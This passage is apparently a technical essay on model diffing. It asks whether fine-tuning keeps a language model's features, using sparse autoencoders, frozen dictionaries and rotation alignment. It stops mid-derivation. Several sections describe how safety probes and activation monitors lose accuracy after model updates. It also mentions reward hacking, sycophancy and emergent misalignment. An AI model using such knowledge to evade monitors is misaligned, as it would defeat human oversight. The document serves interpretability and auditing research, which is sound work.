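# When fine-tuning changes a model's features: basis rotation, feature splitting and measurement artifacts

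## What it means to say that fine-tuning keeps the old features

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions, refuses dangerous requests or reasons at length before it replies. The result is a fine-tuned model, such as a chat model.

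Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning to find what changed. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that this is useful because worrying behaviours such as sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) often emerge during fine-tuning, and the change should be easier to understand than the whole model.

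Researchers in this area often assume that fine-tuning leaves the base model's features unchanged and affects only when and how strongly each one is active.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

For each token, each layer of a model computes a list of numbers called the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so each activation is a vector in a 4,096-dimensional space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the view that properties of the input correspond to directions in this space. They found "feature" hard to define and did not commit to a definition. Here it means a property of the input that the model represents, and we assume the model represents it along a direction. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is then x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions.

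A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to represent many more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can work by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were present most of the time, but it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. A network can tolerate this as long as few features are active together.

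Superposition prevents anyone from reading features off single coordinates. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

h(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here h(x) is the activation on input x, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the decoder vector of dictionary entry i, or latent i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that latent, which is zero for nearly all latents on any one token. Researchers hope that each latent captures one feature, but training doesn't guarantee this. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token. The smallest model they studied, Gemma-2-2B, has activations with 2,304 dimensions, so its dictionaries had about 28 latents per dimension.

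Training an SAE minimises the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, while a further rule keeps the number of active latents small. The older rule is an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) to the training loss. This penalty grows with the strength of the latents as well as their number, so it pushes strengths below the values that would reconstruct the activation best. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposed a rule without this penalty, which keeps the n × k strongest latent values across a batch of n activations and sets the others to zero. Each activation then uses k latents on average, and in the paper's tests some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The choice of rule matters most for crosscoders, dictionaries that researchers train on two models at once, where an L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific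 to one model.

### The fixed-coordinate picture

With primes for the fine-tuned model, the assumption comes to this:

base model: h(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

fine-tuned model: h′(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ′(x) dᵢ

In the fixed-coordinate picture, fine-tuning changes only the strengths of features, while their directions serve as fixed coordinates. Galichin and colleagues hold a strong version of this view, in which fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and adds no new ones. They infer this partly from how well base-model dictionaries reconstruct chat-model activations.

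Fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so it seems unlikely to reorganise a model's features wholesale. If the old features do survive, one labelled dictionary can serve every model fine-tuned from the same base. Earlier studies also suggest that fine-tuning mostly preserves a model's mechanisms. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It usually learned a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few steps of further training on a related task brought back abilities that had seemed lost. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found that a model used largely the same circuit to keep track of entities in a text before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, but performed better afterwards. The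 literature review in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) likewise concludes that fine-tuning mainly modulates existing circuits.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, cite fifteen studies of how fine-tuning changes models but say that conclusive evidence for this view is elusive. They point out that much of that work looked at one narrow circuit or at toy models.

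The evidence also doesn't establish that fine-tuning keeps the old features, because Jain and Prakash studied capabilities and circuits, and a circuit can survive while its directions change. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which applying an invertible linear map M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that read it leaves everything the model computes the same, although its coordinates are completely different.

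In a more direct test, Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the direction that controls refusal in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B from base-model decoder vectors. With 64 latents, they reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular), which leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained. Deleting the rebuilt direction still cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 1.0 to about 0.1, so the old vectors capture something that matters for refusal. The missing part could come from a crude choice of latents or from a direction that the base dictionary lacks, but the experiment doesn't show which.

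### How the picture can fail

Suppose a model has three-dimensional activations, two features and b = 0. Let d₁ = (1, 0, 0) stand for "this request is harmful" and d₂ = (0, 1, 0) for "this text is in French". For a request in French for help with a weapon, the base model has f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, so its activation is (2, 1, 0).

| What happens | In symbols | Activation on the same request |
|---|---|---|
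| Fixed-coordinate picture | f₁ rises to 3; d₁ and d₂ stay | (3, 1, 0) |
| Rotation | d₁ turns by 30° to (0.87, 0, 0.5) | (1.73, 1, 1) |
| Splitting | d₁ gives way to (0.9, 0, 0.44) for weapons and (0.9, 0, −0.44) for insults | (1.8, 1, 0.88) |
| Repurposing | d₁ stays, but f₁ becomes active on other kinds of text, or later layers respond to d₁ differently | (2, 1, 0) |
| Addition | d₃ = (0, 0, 1) appears, for "refuse this", with f₃ = 1 | (2, 1, 1) |
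| Only the dictionary changes | a retrained SAE picks other vectors to describe the same model | (2, 1, 0) |

Rotation, splitting and addition give almost the same activation here, so distinguishing them takes many prompts. Under rotation, the third coordinate is always 0.58 times the first. Under splitting, it is positive or negative depending on the kind of harm. Under addition, it can vary independently of the first. But if the added feature is always active in fixed proportion to d₁, addition cannot be distinguished from rotation, because 2(1, 0, 0) + 1(0, 0, 1) is the same vector as 2(1, 0, 0.5), a turned and lengthened d₁. Safety training pushes towards this situation, since its purpose is to make refusal track harmfulness.

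Some measurements support rotation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in four base models. That direction had turned by 17° to 35° in their fine-tuned successors. Under distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning), control directions built from labels unrelated to safety turned by comparable amounts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models by three methods and found that every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. Training on written-out reasoning about safety gave the most distinct direction in all three models.

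Neither result refutes the fixed-coordinate picture, though. A difference between two averages is a weighted sum of many decoder vectors. If fine-tuning changed only the coefficients in this sum, the sum's direction would change while every decoder vector dᵢ stayed the same.

Repurposing is unusual in this list because it satisfies the fixed-coordinate equations exactly. The meaning of the direction changes, however, so a label written for latent 1 after studying the base model no longer describes what the latent does. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They extracted a direction from the activations of the base Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to the activations of a reasoning model fine-tuned from that base made the model backtrack, that is, drop a line of reasoning and try another. Adding it to the base model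 had no such effect. The version computed from the reasoning model had a cosine of about 0.74 with the base version, an angle of about 42°. They interpret the two as one shared representation, and offer the result as an existence proof from a single model.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in very small networks of a certain type, fine-tuning on limited data can add a feature absent from pretraining while leaving the old features intact. Gradient training therefore does not inherently rule out new features. How often large language models acquire them is an empirical question.

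The last row of the table describes a measurement error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations of Llama 3 8B and varied only the random seed. With 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs. Someone who trained one such SAE on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version could therefore expect most latents to have no match, even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

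Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), however, find in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that fail to reappear contribute little to reconstruction and are concentrated in regions of activation space that do reappear from run to run. The dictionaries often recover the same subspace but represent it with different vectors.

### Why an auditor needs to know which case holds

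Auditors often inspect a fine-tuned model with tools built on the base model. In the example, a 30° rotation lowers the base dictionary's value for "harmful" from 2 to 1.73, which looks the same as a slightly weaker feature. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that two measurements of the same model can differ widely. After Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned on a logical inference task, activations at a late layer kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 with their old values, while the similarity for a frozen dictionary's latents fell to 0.557.

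The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length. Chopra argues that any change in the latents must be a genuine change in the model, because the dictionary stayed fixed. This shows that the activations changed, but not whether a feature weakened, a direction rotated or something new overlapped with old latents.

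Linear probes, classifiers that detect a property from a single direction, run the same risk. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four safety-relevant properties and measured their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, after various model updates. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived but moved away from the old direction.

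Tsatsos, by contrast, found that base-model probes for harmful requests kept their accuracy, with AUC changes between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set, XSTest. The two studies are more compatible than their headline results suggest. Duan's refusal probe also used XSTest prompts, and it had a large drop in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the probe that detects personal information. How badly a tool built on the base model fails after fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on what it is meant to detect.

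The opposite mistake is to spend effort on features that are not new. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used SAE latents to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning that made it broadly misaligned. One latent represented a "toxic persona", and strengthening it in the original GPT-4o was enough to misalign that model too. An auditor who classified this latent as introduced by fine-tuning would look for its origin in the wrong training stage. Minder and colleagues concede that their crosscoder cannot distinguish new latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted.

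### What will count as new

A direction in the base model's activations is usable for a feature if a linear readout could recover the property from it at the layer under study, even if the model doesn't use that direction. From here on, a feature is new only if the base model has no usable direction for it. By this definition, Ward's backtracking direction is not a new feature, although it has a new effect in the reasoning model.

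The definition also does not require a vector outside the span of the old ones. In practice, 65,536 decoder vectors in 2,304 dimensions can be combined to produce any vector, so a real model has no empty axis like the one d₃ occupied in the example. But a base model can lack a single direction along which its activations vary with the property.

Researchers also use weaker senses of "new", and these can disagree. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by the cosine between their decoder vectors, the extent to which they are active on the same inputs (co-activation), and how similarly the model's output changes when each is removed. They prove that the first two measures place no limit on each other. Two latents can share a direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together.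 When the later layers act linearly, similarity of effect is the co-activation multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after those layers have transformed them. Latents that are never active together therefore count as unrelated in effect, even if their directions are parallel.

These definitions apply to two dictionaries of the same model, whose decoder vectors lie in the same space. Comparing directions between a base model and its fine-tuned version is meaningful only if the two activation spaces are still aligned.

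## Applying the base model's dictionary to the fine-tuned model

The least compute-intensive way to check whether two models' activation spaces are still aligned is to run a frozen SAE, trained on the base model, on the fine-tuned model's activations. If fine-tuning left the feature directions fixed, the SAE should fit these activations about as well as it fits the base model's. The test needs no training if someone has already released an SAE for the base model.

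### Scoring the transfer

Let ĥ be the frozen dictionary's reconstruction of a fine-tuned activation h′. The most direct score compares the two:

FVU = Σ‖h′ − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h′ − m‖²

The sums run over many tokens, and m is the mean activation. FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, and explained variance is 1 − FVU. A dictionary that always returned the mean would have an FVU of 1, so a dictionary with negative explained variance reconstructs the activations less accurately than the mean does.

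Explained variance treats all directions alike, including those that later layers ignore. Researchers therefore also measure the effect on the model's predictions. They run the model up to the chosen layer, splice in ĥ in place of h′, let the remaining layers finish, and record how much the next-token loss rises. To put that rise on a scale, they compare it with the loss after replacing the activation with zeros:

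loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_clean)

### Early results on chat models

In 2024, researchers ran this test on three pairs of base and chat models. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both using middle-layer activations on general text. The table shows how each dictionary performed on the chat model.

| Chat model | Dictionary | Active latents per token | Loss added | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
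|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | base | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat | 27 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base | 18 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | 60 | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | 219 | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

The two Mistral dictionaries recover almost the same share of the loss. This score is measured against zeroing the layer, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any sensible reconstruction scores well. The base dictionary's reconstruction adds about a quarter more loss than the chat dictionary's and explains eight percentage points less of the variance. The base dictionary also uses more latents per token than it did on its own model, where it explained 68.1% of the variance with 95. On Qwen, one dictionary recovers more of the loss while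 the other explains more of the variance.

The loss-recovered scale overstates both dictionaries' performance most on the chat model's own replies. Mistral-7B's chat version predicts its replies with a loss of only 0.16. Splicing in the base dictionary raised the loss to 0.49, and splicing in the chat dictionary raised it to 0.46. Loss recovered stayed above 97% in both cases, even though the loss had roughly tripled.

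*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on the loss score. One variant, with a frozen decoder, explained only 27% to 43% of the variance, compared with about 81% for the trained SAE. A good loss score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's vectors match the features of either model.

Transfer failed outright on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat version had weights unusually far from the base model's. It also failed on a small set of tokens whose activations had extremely large norms, which the table leaves out. In Mistral-7B's chat version, these made up about 0.2% of tokens, and nearly all were start-of-text markers or newlines. Including them cut the base dictionary's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% and multiplied its average squared error by more than 500. Training the dictionary further on five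 million chat activations raised explained variance to 65.4%. An auditor who looked only at the average could mistake errors on one token in 450 for a general change in the model's features.

### Newer models and deeper layers

The failure on Gemma v1 did not recur on Gemma 2 2B. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) spliced the base model's dictionary into both the base and chat models. Splicing it in raised the base model's loss by 0.863 and the chat model's by 0.886. The dictionary was rather lossy for both models, but fine-tuning made it hardly any worse.

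*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) compared dictionaries trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, using 1,024 replies generated by the chat version. The base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. The paper speculates that fine-tuning re-weights old features and also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for next-token prediction. These new features would then add to the variance that the base dictionary fails to explain while barely affecting the loss. Small rotations of old features would produce the same pattern, so the gap is a reason to look further but not evidence of new features.

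*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cites these results as showing that base dictionaries transfer faithfully, and applies such dictionaries to all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. This may be fine for many purposes, but transfer at one layer doesn't guarantee transfer at another. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and chat dictionaries at six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps. The two performed almost identically on the chat model at layers 1 to 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base dictionary raised the loss more than the chat dictionary did, especially on the chat model's own replies. The paper attributes this to the base dictionary missing directions needed for following instructions, but the experiment can't distinguish missing directions from rotated ones.

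Using activations from the wrong layer can also change the result. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a base dictionary explained 50% of the variance at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B's chat version. An earlier check gave 82%, but it used activations from a different layer. This 32-point difference is about four times the gap between the base and chat dictionaries on Mistral-7B. The paper relied instead on a causal test, in which intervening on the chosen latents changed the outcome in all 30 cases.

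### Similar activations, different latents

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well on average even when individual latents behave differently after fine-tuning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, checked both reconstruction and latent behaviour for two models fine-tuned on specialised tasks. For each of up to 1,000 latents, it correlated the latent's activity in the base and fine-tuned models on the same text.

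| | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, fine-tuned on chat, then Python |
|---|---|---|
| Activation cosine between the models | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Loss added, base → fine-tuned | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Variance explained, base → fine-tuned | 68% → 58% | 97% → −1,027% |
| Mean correlation per latent | 0.958 | 0.39 |

On the mathematics model, most latents remained active on the same tokens and at similar strengths. Even on the Python model, where reconstruction collapsed, about 10% of the sampled latents had activations that correlated above 0.8 with those on the base model. According to the project, these correlations concern the encoder, which sets the direction a latent reads from. They don't show that the decoder vector, the direction the latent adds back, is still right. If a feature rotates by 30°, as in the earlier example, the old latent would still respond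 with 87% of its former strength, and its activations could correlate almost perfectly with the original ones.

Chopra found a much larger change in latents at nearly the same activation cosine. The starting model was Gemma 3 1B's instruction-tuned version, so "base" here means the model before an extra round of training. Chopra trained it on up to 2,000 examples of one task at a time and ran a frozen dictionary on up to 100 held-out examples per task. These are the final values for MultiNLI, the logical inference task, with a dictionary of 262,144 latents:

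| Layer | Activation cosine | Latent cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The last figure appears as 0.509 in the paper's introduction. Training on other tasks changed the latents less. At layer 22, the latent cosine was 0.708 after training on grade-school mathematics and 0.707 after safety training.

Chopra's result differs from the Mistral result partly because the two used different statistics. The Mistral course project followed one latent at a time across many tokens, whereas Chopra compared all latents at once on each token. The Mistral dictionary also came from an early layer, and Chopra's latents changed least in early layers.

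The gap between Chopra's two columns has a simple source as well. A cosine of 0.96 leaves room for the 28% displacement mentioned earlier, and the dictionary then applies a threshold. Each latent i computes a reading aᵢ from the activation and outputs

fᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > τᵢ, otherwise 0

where τᵢ is a learned threshold. Suppose 20 latents read perpendicular directions and all have a threshold of 1. In the base model, ten of them have readings of 1.1 and ten have readings of 0.9. After fine-tuning the two groups swap. Every reading has moved by only 0.2, and the activations have a cosine of 0.98. But the ten active latents have all switched off and the other ten have switched on, so the latent cosine is zero. No direction has rotated and no feature has appeared.

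Activations can also look more alike than they are because they share a large constant part. The dictionary subtracts an offset before it computes its readings, but the cosine between activations includes that offset. If the offset made up 90% of the squared length in both models and was perpendicular to the rest, an overall cosine of 0.96 would mean a cosine of 0.6 for the part that varies with the input. The size of this effect varies by layer, and an auditor can remove it by subtracting the mean from the activations before computing the cosine.

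### Is every latent change a real change?

Chopra's fixed-dictionary argument shows only that the activations changed. Concluding that fine-tuning rewrote particular concepts also requires assuming that the latents still mean the same thing in the fine-tuned model, and that the size of the change in the latents reflects the size of the change in the model.

Latents can be unstable under ordinary changes in wording, even without fine-tuning. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put a noun in a short sentence, added up to five compatible adjectives, and recorded which latents stayed active on the noun. Latents for "shovel" should stay active when the shovel is described as yellow, but the adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. Among lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer, around 80% had readings near zero on the noun,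 close to the threshold, rather than strongly negative ones. The activations changed in this experiment too, but the model had not acquired new features between the two sentences.

Chopra's paper does not report two controls that would make its result easier to interpret. The first is the dictionary's reconstruction error on the fine-tuned activations, because the latents deserve little trust if the dictionary no longer fits those activations. The second is a noise baseline, which would measure how far the latent cosine falls when random vectors of the same length as the fine-tuning displacement are added to the original activations. Chopra does push activations along the main directions of drift and count the latents that switch on or off, but compares these directions only with one another. If random displacements switched as many latents, the low latent cosine would be little evidence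 of which concepts fine-tuning had affected.

The latent cosine also doesn't show how many latents changed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 7% to 27% of latents had any shift in activation after fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. Since few latents are active on any token, large changes in a few strong ones could lower the cosine considerably even if most latents stayed the same.

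### A case where the geometry changed

Fine-tuning can also move the activations much further. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used several methods to fine-tune its image encoder for image classification, then applied a dictionary trained on the original encoder to the fine-tuned versions.

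| Model | CKA with original | FVU | Latent overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning with an L2 penalty on drift | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on new latents | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in one model with the pattern in the other. Rotating all the activations together, or scaling them by one factor, leaves CKA unchanged, so the fall to 0.40 after standard fine-tuning can't come from a rotation alone. However, a map that stretched some directions more than others could lower CKA without destroying information.

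With an FVU of 1.28, the dictionary reconstructs the activations worse than a constant would, so a latent's failure to activate is weak evidence that its concept is gone. The overlap of 0.19 therefore doesn't justify Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning erased about 80% of semantic concepts.

The L2-penalised model is more informative because the dictionary still fits it. Its geometry and reconstruction error are almost those of the original encoder, yet a third of the latents differ. Chopra found the same gap, but here the reconstruction error is also reported. Some of the turnover may again be among latents close to the activation cutoff, since the dictionary keeps a fixed number active per image and each latent that becomes active must replace another.

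The last row shows that the drift was avoidable. Penalising latents that had been inactive in the original encoder gave 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, the training task, compared with 81.3% for standard fine-tuning. How far an encoder departs from its old features therefore depends on the training method as well as the task. Standard fine-tuning of an image classifier also changes a model more than most chat training does, and the base dictionaries for Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 worked far better on the fine-tuned models.

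### Why a better reconstruction can mislead

The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error can be a worse guide to a model's features than another dictionary, as Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found in one case in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to tell AI-written text from human writing, continued training dictionaries on the activations of both the original model and this detector, and built simple classifiers from the latents.

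The detector's dictionaries left 3% to 5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% to 15% for the original model's. The detector's latents also classified text like the training data better, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.5, compared with 92.6 for the original model's latents. On a test set of unfamiliar text, however, the detector's latents scored 76.1, while the original model's scored 92.2.

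The dictionaries described different models, and they probably did not cause the detector's result on the unfamiliar text, since it did no better without a dictionary, scoring 75.2. At layer 22 the detector's dictionary needed only 7 latents per token, compared with 74 for the original model. Training for one narrow decision seems to have made the detector's activations simpler, and therefore easier to reconstruct. Reconstruction error thus depends on the model as well as the dictionary, so the fairest way to compare two dictionaries is to apply them to the same model and the same text.

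### What a pass and a failure license

A base model's dictionary passes if it explains nearly as much variance in the fine-tuned model's activations as a dictionary trained on that model, with a similar number of active latents and no large errors on particular tokens. An auditor may then use it as a first description of the fine-tuned model. Passing makes a wholesale reorganisation of that layer unlikely, but it gives little information about any single feature.

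Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature that is present on one token in a thousand, where it makes up a quarter of the activation's squared length. Across all tokens it accounts for 0.025% of the squared length, so a dictionary that missed it completely would lose only a few hundredths of a percentage point of explained variance. The dictionary may also be able to reconstruct the feature, because with far more vectors than dimensions it can build a new direction from several old latents, though this activates more of them. It is therefore worth measuring both the error and the number of active latents on prompts that bring out the behaviour, and comparing them with the base model's values on the same prompts.

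If the frozen dictionary reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations poorly, the cause could be a few outlier tokens, the wrong layer, activations with larger norms, a rotation or new features. The first three are quick to check. Even a complete failure doesn't show that the old labels have lost their meaning. *SharedSAE* (2026) kept a set of labelled latents but fitted new encoder and decoder weights to connect them to the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. The result reconstructed the chat model's activations as well as an SAE trained on that model alone, and the latents were active in the same kinds of context as before. This is evidence that the concepts survived, but it doesn't show that their directions stayed the same, because the fitting could change the decoder vectors.

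## Ruling out a change of basis

When a base model's dictionary fits a fine-tuned model badly, the features may all still be present but point in new directions. Such a change of basis is a rotation or other linear map of the activation space that moves directions without changing the information they carry. An auditor needs to rule this out before treating a poor fit as evidence of new content.

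### How a rotation imitates new content

Reduced to two dimensions, the harmful-request and French-text features from the earlier example have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). If fine-tuning rotates the plane by 20°, the directions become (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94). A harmful request in English that used to give the activation (1, 0) now gives (0.94, 0.34). The frozen dictionary still uses the old directions, so it returns 0.94 for "harmful" and 0.34 for "French", although the request contains no French.

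The model still represents the same two properties as before, at the same strength and at right angles. But if the French latent's threshold is below 0.34, the latent now seems to respond to harmful requests, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made it represent a second property.

A harmless French text produces a different error. Its activation is now (−0.34, 0.94). Latents can't be negative, so the dictionary returns 0 for "harmful" and 0.94 for "French", and the reconstruction misses 12% of the activation's squared length. If the auditor trained extra latents on what the dictionary missed, one of them would be active on every French text and could be mistaken for a new feature.

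In a large model, missing variance is probably a more common symptom than a wrong latent becoming active. When a direction turns by 20° towards a random point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the reading of any other latent typically changes by only about 0.007. A wrong latent becomes clearly active only if the direction turns towards it.

### Aligning the two spaces first

The remedy is to estimate the map between the two spaces and undo it before applying the dictionary. The auditor runs both models on the same tokens, subtracts each model's mean activation, and looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

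Σ‖R h − h′‖²

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the space without changing any length or angle. Finding the orthogonal matrix R that best maps the activations h before fine-tuning onto the activations h′ after it, in the least-squares sense, is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If C = Σ h′hᵀ has the singular value decomposition ASBᵀ, the exact solution is R = ABᵀ. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives a few lines of code that use this calculation to recover a 10° rotation between two small weight matrices.

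In the example, R is the 20° turn. Applying its inverse to (0.94, 0.34) returns (1, 0). The dictionary then gives 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "French", and the error on French text also disappears.

A quick check can bound the size of such a rotation. If fine-tuning turned every plane of the space by the same angle, the cosine similarity between each activation's old and new values would equal the cosine of that angle. Chopra's late-layer cosine of 0.96 would then correspond to a turn of about 16°, though the angle might be larger after the auditor subtracts the mean.

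An orthogonal map can undo only movement that the whole space shares. If one feature rotates while its many neighbours don't, the neighbours largely determine R and the mismatch remains. This is useful because a feature-level comparison should detect movement relative to other features. But an orthogonal map can't correct for stretching, and fine-tuning may lengthen some directions more than others. An affine map, h ↦ Mh + c, can also stretch, shear and shift the space.

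Model stitching fits a simple map of this kind between layers of two models, so that computation can start in one model and finish in the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained two affine maps together, one in each direction. Their loss penalised the squared error of each map and any difference between an activation and its value after passing through both maps. With such maps, an auditor can transfer a whole dictionary by replacing each decoder vector dᵢ with Mdᵢ and converting the encoder with the map in the opposite direction.

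Chen and colleagues compared models of different sizes, not base models with their fine-tuned versions. When they stitched the first layers of GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the combined model had a next-token loss of 3.08, close to the small model's 3.07 and worse than the medium model's 2.77. Between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, transferred dictionaries fitted better than random ones but clearly worse than a dictionary trained on the larger model. They attribute part of the shortfall to the smaller model's narrower activations, which can reach only a subspace of the larger model's. This limit doesn't apply to a base model and its fine-tuned version, which have the same width.

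A map that works well on average can still fail for particular features. In the same study, steering vectors that change the language of a model's reply transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between.

### When the map is too flexible

An affine map between two 2,304-dimensional spaces has about 5.3 million parameters. With 2,305 tokens or fewer, it can usually map any set of activations onto any other exactly, even if the models have nothing in common. The auditor therefore has to fit the map on one set of tokens and test it on another. The auditor should also exclude the few outlier tokens with extremely large activations from the fit.

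Even a map that passes this test can hide real differences. Suppose the base model has a direction for "refuse this" with a strength of 0.01, and safety training raises it to 1. An affine map can multiply that direction by 100 and match the fine-tuned model perfectly. The feature isn't new, since the base model already had a usable direction for it, but amplifying it may be the main effect of training. An orthogonal map can't rescale directions, so the change would remain visible.

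| Map | What it removes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing, but a rotation looks like new content |
| Orthogonal | Rotations and reflections of the whole space | Part of a new direction that always accompanies an old one |
| Affine | Also stretching, shearing and shifts | Also the amplification of a faint direction |

The entry for orthogonal maps refers to the case described earlier, in which refusal is always active in fixed proportion to harmfulness, so addition looks the same as rotation. The auditor can't tell them apart with more text of the same kind and needs prompts that break this proportion, such as harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

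It also helps to fit the map on ordinary text and then apply it to prompts that elicit the behaviour under study. The map is then unlikely to learn the behaviour itself, so any differences between the models that it fails to account for are candidates for closer study. Researchers can also use stitching to score how exclusive a latent is to one model.

### What a frozen dictionary loses when the space turns

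*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) analyses the reconstruction error that results from keeping an old dictionary. It replaces the SAE with a linear autoencoder, a simpler model with no thresholds or sparsity rule. The autoencoder keeps k perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of a matrix W, and reconstructs each mean-subtracted activation h as Ph, where P = WWᵀ projects onto the subspace they span. Its average squared error is tr[(I − P)Σ], where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The subspace spanned by the k directions with the most variance minimises this error.

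Let P₀ be the best projection for the original model, and P_t the best one after t rounds of further training, when the covariance is Σ_t. The staleness penalty is the extra error from keeping the old projection:

S(t) = tr[(P_t − P₀)Σ_t]

It can't be negative, because P_t is by definition the best projection for Σ_t. Its size depends on the principal angles between the old and new subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Writing Θ for the full set of angles, Gupte and colleagues prove that

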